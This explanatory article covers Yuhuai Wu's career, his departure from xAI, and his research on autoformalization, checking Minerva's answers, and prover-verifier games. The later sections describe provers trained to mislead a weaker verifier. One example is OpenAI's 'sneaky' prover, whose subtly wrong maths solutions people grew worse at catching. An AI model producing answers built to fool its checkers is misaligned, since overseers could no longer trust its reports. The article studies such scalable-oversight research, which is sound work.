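# Yuhuai (Tony) Wu: machine mathematical reasoning, checkable answers and xAI

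## Wu's career and the problem of checking machine reasoning

Yuhuai Wu, who goes by Tony, is a machine-learning researcher who has spent most of his career trying to get computers to do mathematics. He worked on this at the University of Toronto, Stanford and Google, and co-founded Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2023. He led xAI's reasoning team and resigned in February 2026. On his University of Toronto homepage, *Yuhuai(Tony) Wu*, he says his main interest is "building machines that can reason" and that he chose mathematics as a starting point, with the aim of "creating an automated mathematician".

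Mathematics suits that aim because its answers are right or wrong and there is often some way to find out which. The same feature makes Wu's work relevant to whether people can trust AI. A machine's reasoning is useful only if someone can tell whether it is good, and the person who asked the question is often less able to do that than the machine that answered it. The checking is therefore left to a program, another model or an answer key. If researchers train a model on whatever passes the check, the model gets better at passing, including in ways they did not foresee. Wu's research and his time at xAI both raise the questions of what checks a machine's reasoning and what bad reasoning can still pass.

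### Toronto, Stanford and Google

Wu comes from Jiande, near Hangzhou in eastern China, and moved to Canada for high school. He earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of New Brunswick in 2015 and a PhD in machine learning from the University of Toronto in 2021, according to The Free Press Journal. Wu names Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba as his supervisors, though some press profiles name Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer.

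Before xAI, Wu interned at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he co-authored the 2019 *Nature* paper on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with the computer scientist Percy Liang and the psychologist Jay McClelland, and he joined Google as a research scientist in 2021. His homepage gives no dates for either post, but they probably overlapped. At Google he belonged to N2Formal, Christian Szegedy's formal mathematics team. In 2021 he also led the reasoning section of a large multi-author report on the opportunities and risks of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

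Much of Wu's early and supporting work supplied parts that a reasoning machine might need. ACKTR (2017) was a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It used an approximation that took little computation to estimate how sensitive the program's behaviour was to each adjustment, and it limited how far that behaviour could change in one update, so that the program learned from fewer trials without suddenly getting worse. INT (2021) generated inequality problems to order, so that researchers could test a theorem-proving model on theorems unlike those it had trained on, which is one way to separate reasoning from recall. LIME, from the same year, first trained a model on meaningless strings of symbols arranged to imitate deduction, induction and abduction (guessing which case would explain a result). The researchers hoped that this training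 would carry over to real mathematics. *Memorizing Transformers* (2022) gave a language model a store of its own internal records of earlier text, so that it could look up a definition from far back in a long document. AlphaGeometry, which *Nature* published in 2024 with Wu as the second of five authors, paired a language model with a rule-based deduction program to solve olympiad geometry problems. The model suggests extra points and lines for the diagram, and the deduction program works out what follows. A poor suggestion wastes computing time but can't produce a false proof, because only the deduction program draws conclusions.

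### The founding of xAI

Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with eleven co-founders, including Wu. Wu had already worked with several of the other ten. Ba had supervised his doctorate and Szegedy had run his team at Google. Guodong Zhang had co-written a 2021 paper with him on prover-verifier games, in which a strong, untrusted model tries to convince a weaker, trusted one. Igor Babuschkin was the second-named author of the AlphaStar paper. The other six were Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen, Ross Nordeen, Kyle Kosic, Greg Yang and Zihang Dai. Fortune (2023) reported that Kroiss and Pohlen came from Google and DeepMind, Nordeen from Tesla, Kosic from OpenAI and Yang from Microsoft.

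Wu's Toronto homepage still describes him as "now at a stealth startup". The startup is almost certainly xAI, rather than something he founded after leaving it, because the latest news item on the page dates from July 2023. On a later homepage, also titled *Yuhuai(Tony) Wu*, he calls himself a co-founder of xAI and names six projects as his own: STaR (a method for training a model on its own successful reasoning), Minerva (a language model for quantitative problems), autoformalization (the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language), AlphaGeometry, Memorizing Transformers and AlphaStar.

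Wu led the reasoning team at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, and reported directly to Musk, according to The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026).

### The resignation and the other founders' exits

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Wu resigned in a post on X about a week later. Accounts of the date differ by a day. The copy of the post in LatestLY's *Yuhuai 'Tony' Wu, Co-Founder of xAI, Resigns and Thanks Elon Musk* (2026) is dated 10 February. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, put the departure on Monday the 9th, while Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, gave the time as "early Tuesday". A post made in California around midnight would fit all three accounts. Ba announced his departure later on Tuesday.

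Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) noted that neither man gave a reason for leaving or detailed his next plans in his post. Both thanked Musk. Wu wrote that it was time for his "next chapter" and that a small team armed with AI could move mountains. *杭州95后小伙，5亿买走硅谷城堡*, by 鹭羽 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, presents those lines as his reason for going, but they express a hope for what comes next and don't explain why he left.

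Other people have offered explanations. The Financial Times reported, in Reuters' summary, that Ba's resignation followed tensions in his technical team over demands to improve the company's models, but that report is about Ba, not Wu. The Decoder noted that Wu left soon after Grok had let users make fake nude images for weeks, but thought a connection unlikely because his farewell was so friendly. The tone of a farewell is weak evidence either way. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported Zhang's exit along with Musk's statement on 12 March, a month after Wu left, that xAI "was not built right first time around". The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) described this admission as apparent support for the founders' decision to leave. That may be right for some of them, but Musk's opinion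 in March doesn't show what Wu thought in February.

Press reports also disagree on whether Wu was the fourth founder to go or the fifth. Both numbers come from the same list. Kosic left for OpenAI in mid-2024, Szegedy left in February 2025, Babuschkin in August 2025 and Yang in January 2026. That makes Wu the fifth since the founding and the fourth within about a year. The Chinese news site DoNews, on its topic page *xAI*, gave both figures side by side; a report that keeps the "four" and drops the "past year" turns him into the fourth. (Nolan made a related slip, placing Kosic's 2024 exit among those of the past year.)

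Ba's departure left six of the twelve original founders, including Musk. Pohlen left in late February, Zhang on 12 March, and Dai by the middle of March. Kroiss told people in March that he was leaving, and Nordeen reportedly left on 27 March, which left Musk as the only founder still there. DoNews reported that Musk dissolved xAI as a separate company in May and renamed it SpaceXAI.

Some of the others have since started companies. Babuschkin raised $1.1 billion for River AI in August 2026, and in November Zhang, Dai and Kroiss launched Epochal, a startup building AI that forecasts events, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*. In mid-August 鹭羽 wrote that there was still no news of a company from Wu, and the English-language press had reported none by early December.

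### Right answers from wrong steps

The difficulty at the centre of Wu's research is that wrong reasoning can produce a right answer. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.

The answer is correct, but the method is nonsense because only common factors can be cancelled, and the sixes here are just digits. Crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. A teacher who looks only at final answers would still have no reason to mark the first solution down. The trick also happens to work on 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so a pupil who used it would get full marks on a test of those three fractions and the first one.

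A language model's written solution can go wrong in the same way, at greater length and in places where few readers would look. There are three broad ways to check one:

- A proof assistant is a program, such as Isabelle or Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language.
- A trained verifier is a second model, which reads the solution and has learned to judge whether it is right.
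- A known final answer is an entry in an answer key, which a simple program compares with the last line of the solution while ignoring everything above it.

Checking against an answer key takes little work, but it passes the pupil's 1/4. A trained verifier can read ordinary prose and may well flag the crossed-out sixes, but it misses some errors, and a model trained to get its approval has ample opportunity to find which ones. A proof assistant is the strictest of the three and takes the most work to use, because somebody first has to put the mathematics into a form it can process.

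*A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats theorem proving as a range, from informal argument in ordinary language to strict derivation inside a formal system. A textbook proof leaves gaps for an educated reader to fill, while a formal proof, such as one written in Lean, leaves none. The author first writes a formal statement, which is the claim in the language of the proof assistant, and then a proof that builds on definitions, axioms and theorems already in the library. A small core program, the kernel, checks that the rules of the logic permit each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Proof assistants also come with tools that search for routine steps automatically, but the kernel checks their output too, so a bug in a search tool cannot by itself make a false theorem pass.

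In Lean, with its standard mathematics library, the claim about 16/64 takes one line:

```
example : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
```

Everything between the first colon and the `:=` is the formal statement. The symbol ℚ tells Lean to treat the numbers as fractions, and `norm_num` is one of the automatic tools, here for arithmetic. It finds a legitimate proof and the kernel accepts it. The pupil's proof would fail, because the library contains no theorem that allows anyone to strike out matching digits. Nor could anyone prove such a theorem, with 12/24 as a counterexample. (A user could add the rule as an axiom, without proof, which is why a careful reader also looks at which axioms a proof relies on.)

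This is about as strong as a check on reasoning gets. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, or whether the writer was trying to deceive. A reader has to trust the kernel and the axioms, and then one thing more, which is easy to overlook. Take the pupil's false claim about 12/24 and leave out the ℚ:

```
example : 12 / 24 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts this. Without the ℚ, it treats the numbers as natural numbers (the whole numbers from 0 upwards), and its division of natural numbers rounds down, so both sides equal 0. Every step of the proof is valid, but the formal statement no longer means what the pupil intended. The kernel does not check for that mismatch, so a person who knows both the original question and the formal language has to.

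## Translating mathematics into proofs a computer can check

Nearly all mathematics is written in ordinary prose and notation, which a proof assistant can't read, and translating it by hand is slow. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Szegedy, who later ran Wu's team at Google, proposed that machines should learn to do the translating, which is called autoformalization.

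Szegedy wanted translation to do more than save labour. He thought any reasoning precise enough to state formally is mathematical, so a machine that could learn every branch of mathematics could learn to reason about anything precise. It would need an enormous number of theorems to practise on, and formal libraries hold only a tiny share of what mathematicians know. The machine could invent its own theorems, but nobody has defined "interesting" well enough to steer it, and people might be unable to decipher the result, so the theorems have to come from human writing. Szegedy expected translation and reasoning to improve each other, because a better translator gives the prover more theorems to attempt, and a better prover can fill the gaps that prose leaves.

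The paper, dated July 2019, predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning "in the next decade", by about the middle of 2029, and said the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. It also warned that if the filter on translations was too weak, the system would train on its own mistranslations and produce worse and worse ones.

### What Codex got right and wrong

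Three years later, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), including Szegedy, tested in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* whether existing language models could already translate. They used Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing computer code, neither of which had special training for the task. They showed each model a few problems with their Isabelle translations and then gave it a new problem. A formal statement has to assert something, so they added the known answer to each question, which turned "how many are left over?" into the claim that three are left over.

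There was little reason to expect success. One of the largest Isabelle libraries, the Archive of Formal Proofs, comes to 180 megabytes, at most 0.18% of Codex's training data, and the web has almost no text that pairs ordinary mathematics with Isabelle code. Codex nevertheless translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad perfectly. The problem asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. In Isabelle's notation, Codex's version reads:

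```
theorem
  fixes f :: "nat ⇒ nat"
  assumes "∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987"
  shows False
```

The first line after `theorem` introduces a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, which is what "to themselves" means. The next line is the assumption that the function has the forbidden property, and the last is the conclusion, a contradiction. This is a standard way to state that something doesn't exist, but it isn't spelled out in the problem.

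Codex failed on a much shorter sentence, the theorem that any product of compact spaces is compact. (Compactness is a property from topology, the study of shape and continuity.) "Product" has several meanings in mathematics, and this theorem needs a product of topological spaces. Codex used ∏, Isabelle's symbol for multiplying things such as numbers. The correct conclusion is `compact_space (product_topology X I)`, and the statement should also have introduced I, the set of labels for the spaces. A reader who knew topology but not Isabelle's libraries could easily miss the mistake.

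To find out how common such errors were, the researchers checked Codex's translations of 150 random competition problems by hand and judged 38 (25.3%) perfect. The most common fault, found in 46 translations, was a mismatch between an informal concept and its formal definition. For instance, Codex often failed to connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum. It misapplied functions in 35 translations and left out or garbled assumptions in 26. Some translations had several faults. Examples in the prompt helped. Codex at first invented a term, `linear f`, that Isabelle doesn't have, but it translated the same problem correctly after seeing a related one that explained what a line was.

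Codex did better at translating in the other direction, turning 29 of 38 formal statements into more or less correct English. But the researchers marked these translations less strictly, because they assumed a human reader would fill in obvious context.

### Training a prover on the translations

Although only one in four translations succeeded, Wu and colleagues used them as practice material for Thor, a neural theorem prover that Wu had helped to build. *Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses language models' difficulty in choosing which earlier theorems to cite. Many proof steps depend on citing the right ones, and the Archive of Formal Proofs has more than 200,000 to choose from. Steps from the paper's language model that cited earlier theorems advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time, compared with 28.2% for steps that cited none.

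Isabelle already has a tool for this job called Sledgehammer. It sends the current goal, along with hundreds of possibly relevant theorems, to outside automated provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the theorems in that proof to rebuild it inside Isabelle's kernel. Thor trains a language model on existing proofs in which a marker replaces the steps that Sledgehammer could handle. The model learns when to write the marker, and Thor runs Sledgehammer whenever it does. On 3,000 theorems held back from training, the language model alone proved 39%, Sledgehammer alone 25.7% and Thor 57%.

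Wu and colleagues then trained Thor by expert iteration, which repeatedly retrains a model on its own checked successes. Codex translated 3,908 competition problems into Isabelle, and 3,363 of the translations were syntactically valid. Thor tried to prove these, the researchers retrained it on the proofs that Isabelle accepted, and the retrained prover tried again. They then retrained the original Thor on the accepted proofs from both rounds. They tested each version on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-level statements, half of which form the test set.

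| Prover | Translated theorems proved, of 3,363 | miniF2F test score |
|---|---|---|
| Thor before the loop | 782 | 29.9% |
| After one round | 1,011 | 34.0% |
| After two rounds | – | 35.2% |

The previous best score was 29.6%, so the practice clearly helped, even though most of the material was probably wrong. Isabelle accepted the syntax of 86% of the translations, but the hand check of problems from the same collection found only about 25% faithful. If that sample was typical, about 990 of the 3,908 translations were faithful, and around six in ten were well-formed statements of something other than the original problem. Thor proved 1,011 of the translations. It is unlikely to have proved every faithful one, so many of its proofs were probably valid proofs of the wrong theorem.

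The errors did little harm for this purpose, because a prover can learn technique from a correct proof even if the theorem was mistranslated. People had written the miniF2F statements by hand, so Codex's mistranslations couldn't inflate the scores. The researchers also didn't retrain Codex on its own output, so they avoided the spiral that Szegedy had warned about. The errors matter far more when someone wants to know whether the original claim is true, because the proof assistant certifies only the formal statement.

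### From a rough proof to a formal outline

The 2022 experiment translated statements and left the prover to find proofs without help. But mathematicians have usually already written a proof in prose. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), with Wu as one of two senior authors, used those prose proofs as guides. First, a person or a language model drafts an informal proof. Codex then converts it into a formal sketch, which states the main intermediate claims in Isabelle and leaves their justifications blank. Sledgehammer and a set of simpler tactics then try to fill each blank.

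One of their examples is the claim that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square. A square is never negative, so 28(a − 5/28)² ≥ 0, which expands to 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, replacing it with 1 makes the left side larger, and the claim follows. The formal sketch states these steps as separate claims, each small enough for the automation to prove.

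On the miniF2F test set, the automation alone proved 20.9% of the theorems. It proved 39.3% with sketches based on human proofs and 38.9% with sketches based on drafts by the largest version of Google's Minerva. A draft could contain mistakes and still be useful, because a false intermediate claim would leave a blank in the sketch that the automation could not fill.

The method works so well partly because people supplied the formal statements, though even people made mistakes in them. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues published corrections to numerous errors in miniF2F but used the original statements in their experiments so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

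### Checking Minerva's answers

Minerva writes out solutions step by step, entirely in prose, without a calculator or proof assistant. To build it, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, trained PaLM further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from mathematical web pages and scientific preprints, keeping the formulas that text-cleaning tends to remove. Wu was one of the paper's fourteen authors.

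Minerva's scores rose when the researchers asked for many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This method, called majority voting, works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, the largest Minerva model scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The previous best published score was 6.9%.

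These scores only check final answers against an answer key, and Lewkowycz and colleagues measured how often a right answer came with bad reasoning. They read a mid-sized Minerva's solutions to 100 problems, 20 at each of five difficulty levels. Overall, an estimated 8% of the solutions with the right answer had wrong or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level the figure was 30%, though it rests on at most 20 solutions. The rate was also about 30% on problems where the vote had failed but a single one of 256 attempts had reached the right answer. Searching many attempts for correct answers will therefore also turn up more bad reasoning.

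Majority voting can't correct an error that most of the attempts share. *Don’t Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) uses autoformalization to address this. Wu and Szegedy were both co-authors and had done the work at Google before they left for xAI. In one of the problems, a herd of two-humped camels and one-humped dromedaries has 180 heads and 304 humps, and the question is how many dromedaries there are. Minerva's most common answer was wrong. For each proposed answer, the new method has a language model write a formal statement that includes it. For the answer 56, the statement assumes that camels plus dromedaries make 180 and that twice the camels plus the dromedaries make 304, and it concludes that there are 56 dromedaries. Isabelle can prove this. A faithful statement with any other number in the conclusion would be false, so no proof of it exists.

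The researchers did this for 64 solutions per problem, with ten attempts at translating each one. They also had the model turn the prose solution into a formal sketch, as in Draft, Sketch, and Prove. They kept a solution if any of its ten translations passed, then chose the final answer by a vote among the kept solutions, or among all 64 if none passed. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the new method got 79.4% right, compared with 67.2% for majority voting. Averaged over five problem sets, the score rose from 61.5% to 68.2%. GPT-3.5 translated the statements in those tests. When Minerva did all the translating, the new method scored 71.4% on GSM8K and averaged 65.0% over the five sets.

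Here a mistranslation can cause a wrong answer to be accepted, because that answer may be right for the mistranslated problem. Allowing ten attempts increases the risk, since one such error is enough. Zhou and colleagues added two filters. The first replaces the conclusion of each formal statement with "False" and has Isabelle try to prove it. If Isabelle succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other (the translator may have required x to be both above and below zero) and would prove anything, so the statement is worthless. In the second filter, a language model judges whether the translation is faithful, so the check again relies on a reader that can misinterpret prose. Removing either filter lowered the scores by between 0.4 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on the subject.

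Some errors got past both. The researchers give the example of 1 − 2 + 3, which equals 2. If the translator declares the numbers to be natural numbers, Isabelle evaluates it as 3, because natural numbers can't go below zero and so 1 − 2 comes out as 0. The Lean statement about 12/24 contains the same kind of trap.

The method also checks reasoning less often than its name implies. School problems are easy enough that, given a correct formal statement, Isabelle's automation can often prove it directly. Isabelle then confirms only the answer, so a solution that reaches it by invalid steps, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, would still pass. In number theory, with Minerva translating, the method beat majority voting by 8.2 points, and by 5.5 points when the researchers left out the written solutions.

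### Faithfulness since 2022

Stronger models translate better, but not reliably. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024; this is Yifan Wu) gave GPT-4 a problem about multiplying 0.666… (recurring) by 6. Two of its four translations used the exact fraction 2/3, but the others used 0.66 and 0.6666, which makes the claimed answer of 4 false. Over two benchmarks, the chance of finding a correct translation was 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher among ten attempts than in the first alone. GPT-4 could often produce a faithful translation but needed a separate method to select it. The researchers tested which candidates were logically equivalent to one another, and translated each one back into English to compare it with the original.

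Any accuracy figure in this field depends on who or what judges the translations. Weng, Du and colleagues caution in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) that a formal statement that compiles may still be wrong. The usual remedy is to have a language model compare it with the original, but *Beyond LLM Judge* (October 2026) gives a reason to doubt this method. Its checks, which plug in numbers and look for contradictory assumptions, caught subtle translation errors that every language-model judge in the experiments had missed. However, these checks need either a complete proof or a theorem with something to calculate.

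Mathematicians have nonetheless adopted formal translation. Nature reported in 2026 that language models used as proofreaders miss many errors and flag some that don't exist, and that researchers consider translation into Lean safer. The Californian start-up Math, Inc. used an automatic translator to speed up the formalization of work that had won a Fields Medal.

### Szegedy's forecast and the proofs of 2026

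In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that a map built from polynomials must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 at every point but sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Checking this takes only algebra. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, told Fortune (2026) that the result showed the potential of language models to become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had foreseen. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, said the result could be confirmed but that current AI gives the "how" without the "why".

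The autumn's results needed long proofs, which were translated into Lean so that a computer could check them. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. A Lean version was ready the next day, and the company published both that month, as OpenAI (2026) recounted in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with Lean versions. By comparison, formalizing the Kepler proof had taken people more than 20 person-years.

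Faithfulness is a smaller problem for theorems like these than for Codex's 3,908 exercises. A famous conjecture has a short statement, and many specialists have a reason to compare it with the Lean version and the definitions that version relies on. Nobody checks thousands of translated exercises that carefully, or a translation that a chatbot makes to verify one answer.

Szegedy's deadline is still more than two years off, and in mathematics his forecast already looks good. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, told Understanding AI in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. The claim about general reasoning is wider, and theorems alone can't settle it. It is also in doubt whether machines will get there the way Szegedy expected, by translating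 human mathematics and practising on it. In the local smoothing case, the proof came first and the Lean version was made afterwards as a check. The model may still have practised on formal proofs during training, but the order isn't evidence that it did. Szegedy still holds to the idea. By September 2025 he was chief scientist at the start-up Morph Labs, and in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) he presents autoformalization as a path both to safer AI and to models that surpass human scientists.

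Wu's influence on this work is easier to trace in research papers than at the big laboratories. *Safe* (2025) translates individual steps of a model's reasoning into Lean, so that an inequality before a step becomes the assumption and the inequality after it becomes the statement to prove. It credits the 2022 paper for its method of prompting a model with examples. Weng and colleagues cite the same paper for the idea that language models and formal systems can improve each other. Two benchmark and evaluation papers from the second half of 2026, *FaithformBench* (2026) and *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), cite both the 2022 paper and *Don't Trust: Verify*.

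Other work is only similar. *FANS* (2025) uses Lean to choose among a model's prose answers, much as Zhou and colleagues had used Isabelle, but it says that few if any studies had made the idea work. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), whose name recalls Draft, Sketch, and Prove, describes that method's setting as substantially different. In the proofs of autumn 2026, a language model found the argument and a proof assistant checked it, as Wu and Szegedy had hoped, but this doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic took the approach from them.

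## Prover-verifier games: training a model to convince a weaker checker

Most questions people ask a language model can't be written as theorems for Isabelle or Lean, so a trained verifier, which can make mistakes, often has to check the answers. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier alongside a model that tries to fool it, so that the verifier learns from its mistakes, and worked out when it becomes hard to fool. Wu was the third of four authors. The others were Cem Anil; Guodong Zhang, who later co-founded xAI with Wu; and Roger Grosse, one of Wu's doctoral supervisors.

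The game has two neural networks. The verifier is weak but trusted, and it has to answer a yes-or-no question. The prover is more powerful and sends the verifier one message about the question. Its aim is always to get a yes, whatever the truth. Each network trains to make its own loss as small as possible:

```
verifier:  L_v = E[ −log p_v(y  | x, z) ]
prover:    L_p = E[ −log p_v(y′ | x, z) ],   with y′ = 1 (yes) every time
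```

Here x is the problem, z is the prover's message and y is the true answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The term p_v(y | x, z) is the probability the verifier gives to the true answer after reading the message, and E is the average over problems and messages. The quantity −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The only difference between the two losses is that the verifier's rewards the true answer while the prover's rewards yes.

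When the true answer is yes, both networks benefit if the verifier outputs yes, so the prover helps. When the true answer is no, the prover can lower its loss only by misleading the verifier. The verifier isn't given the true answer, so the prover's message is useful only if the verifier can check it.

Computer scientists have studied such pairs since the 1980s as "interactive proofs", and the paper takes two standards from that work. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to accept when the right answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it to accept when the right answer is no. Anil and colleagues restate these standards using recall (the share of true yes cases that the verifier accepts) and precision (the share of its acceptances that are right). Completeness means that some prover gives perfect recall, and soundness means that every prover gives perfect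 precision. Soundness is much harder to test because nobody can try every prover.

### Which network commits first

Whether the game produces a sound and complete verifier depends on the order in which the networks choose their strategies and the problem appears. A strategy is a network's full set of weights, which determines how it responds to any problem. A network that commits first has to account for the other's response. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders at equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing its strategy.

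| Order | Result at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Always sound and complete |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Always sound and complete |
| Both networks together, then problem | Can be sound and complete, but the verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | The prover sends only uninformative messages |
| The four orders with the problem before the verifier | The verifier already knows the answer and doesn't learn to check |

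Letting the verifier go first rules out a flawed rule at equilibrium, provided that a flawless one is available, as the paper assumes. A rule is flawed if some prover can get a yes when the correct answer is no, or if no prover can get a yes when the correct answer is yes. Either flaw leaves the verifier's loss above zero. The verifier would do better to choose a flawless rule, which would bring its loss down to zero because the prover's best response would be to send valid proofs.

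If the problem appears before the verifier chooses, the verifier can pick "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right for that problem, and get full marks without checking anything.

A small example, the binary erasure channel, shows how the remaining failures arise. The prover sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the verifier has to name the bit from the prover's message alone. The prover always argues for 1. It can send "1" only if the bit is 1, "0" only if the bit is 0, and a blank in either case. The message "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1.

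Suppose the prover commits first. If it sends the proof whenever the bit is 1, the verifier can infer that any other message means 0, and the prover's loss on the zeros is infinite. If it always sends a blank, the verifier's best estimate is 1/2, and the prover's loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If it sends the proof for half of the ones, only a third of the blanks come from ones, so the verifier's estimate after a blank drops to 1/3 and the prover's average loss rises to about 0.82. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing about the bit. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

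If the verifier commits first, it can decide to answer 1 only when it receives "1". The prover then sends the proof whenever it can, and when the bit is 0, nothing it sends will make the verifier answer 1.

When both networks commit at the same time, that good outcome is an equilibrium. So is a useless one in which the prover sends only blanks and the verifier ignores every message, because neither network can do better by changing alone. Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient training still reaches the good outcome in this example if the prover starts by sending every permitted message some of the time and the verifier learns much faster than the prover. The verifier soon becomes more likely to accept "1" than a blank, so the prover sends "1" more often when it can. A growing share of the blanks then comes from zeros, and the verifier learns to reject them.

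The researchers relied on this in their experiments because training one network to anticipate another's best response takes a lot of computation. They trained the prover and verifier in alternation, which approximates both committing to their strategies at the same time, and then tested whether the verifier had become hard to fool.

### Finding the plus

The harder of their two experiments used images of 10 by 10 red and blue squares, each containing one plus sign three squares across. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue, but it could examine only small parts of the image, and the prover's message gave it a location to examine. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

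High accuracy during training would have been weak evidence, because the verifier might have learned an accidental feature of the prover's messages that differs between true and false claims. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by directly adjusting the numbers in the message to push the verifier towards yes. They made the same attacks on a verifier trained with a cooperative prover, which always argued for the truth.

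Both verifiers kept perfect recall. Against the further-trained prover, the paper reports a precision of 1.0 for the verifier from the game and 0.0 for the one trained with a cooperative partner. Against directly optimized messages, the figures were 0.99 and 0.0. The 0.0 figures can't be precision, because a verifier that accepts every true claim has a precision above zero. The paper's captions also call the numbers specificity, the share of false claims that a verifier rejects, which is the more plausible reading. It would mean that the cooperatively trained verifier accepted every false claim, while the one from the game rejected about 99% even under the stronger attack.

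The 0.99 is a best case, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. They also acknowledged that the verifier might accept false proofs that their attacks had failed to find. Their theorems describe exact equilibria, which real training only approximates, and they warned that a system deployed before reaching equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Both tasks were toy problems with an obvious way to check the answer, so it remained open whether the game could find a checking method that nobody already knew.

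### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They studied legibility, meaning how easily a person or a weaker model can check a written solution. They used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, and the main prover was trained with about a thousand times as much compute as the verifier.

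In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given at most 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on those from the heavily trained model as on less optimized ones.

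The game was meant to prevent this. A single model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that convince it. In each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so it can learn to reject tricks that worked before. They then train the provers against that verifier.

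In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which made her 15 and her father 75. The multiplication in that solution is all correct, but the prover translated the words into the wrong arithmetic. A proof assistant can likewise certify a formal statement that mistranslates the original problem.

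In the main human test, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments. By the end of the game, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the prover had become much better at maths. But its accuracy had risen only about half as much as it did with training on right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

Surprisingly, the method helped people even though the provers had trained only to convince a small model. The evidence is weaker for the sneaky prover. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at spotting its errors as training progressed, but the ten judges in this pilot saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline.

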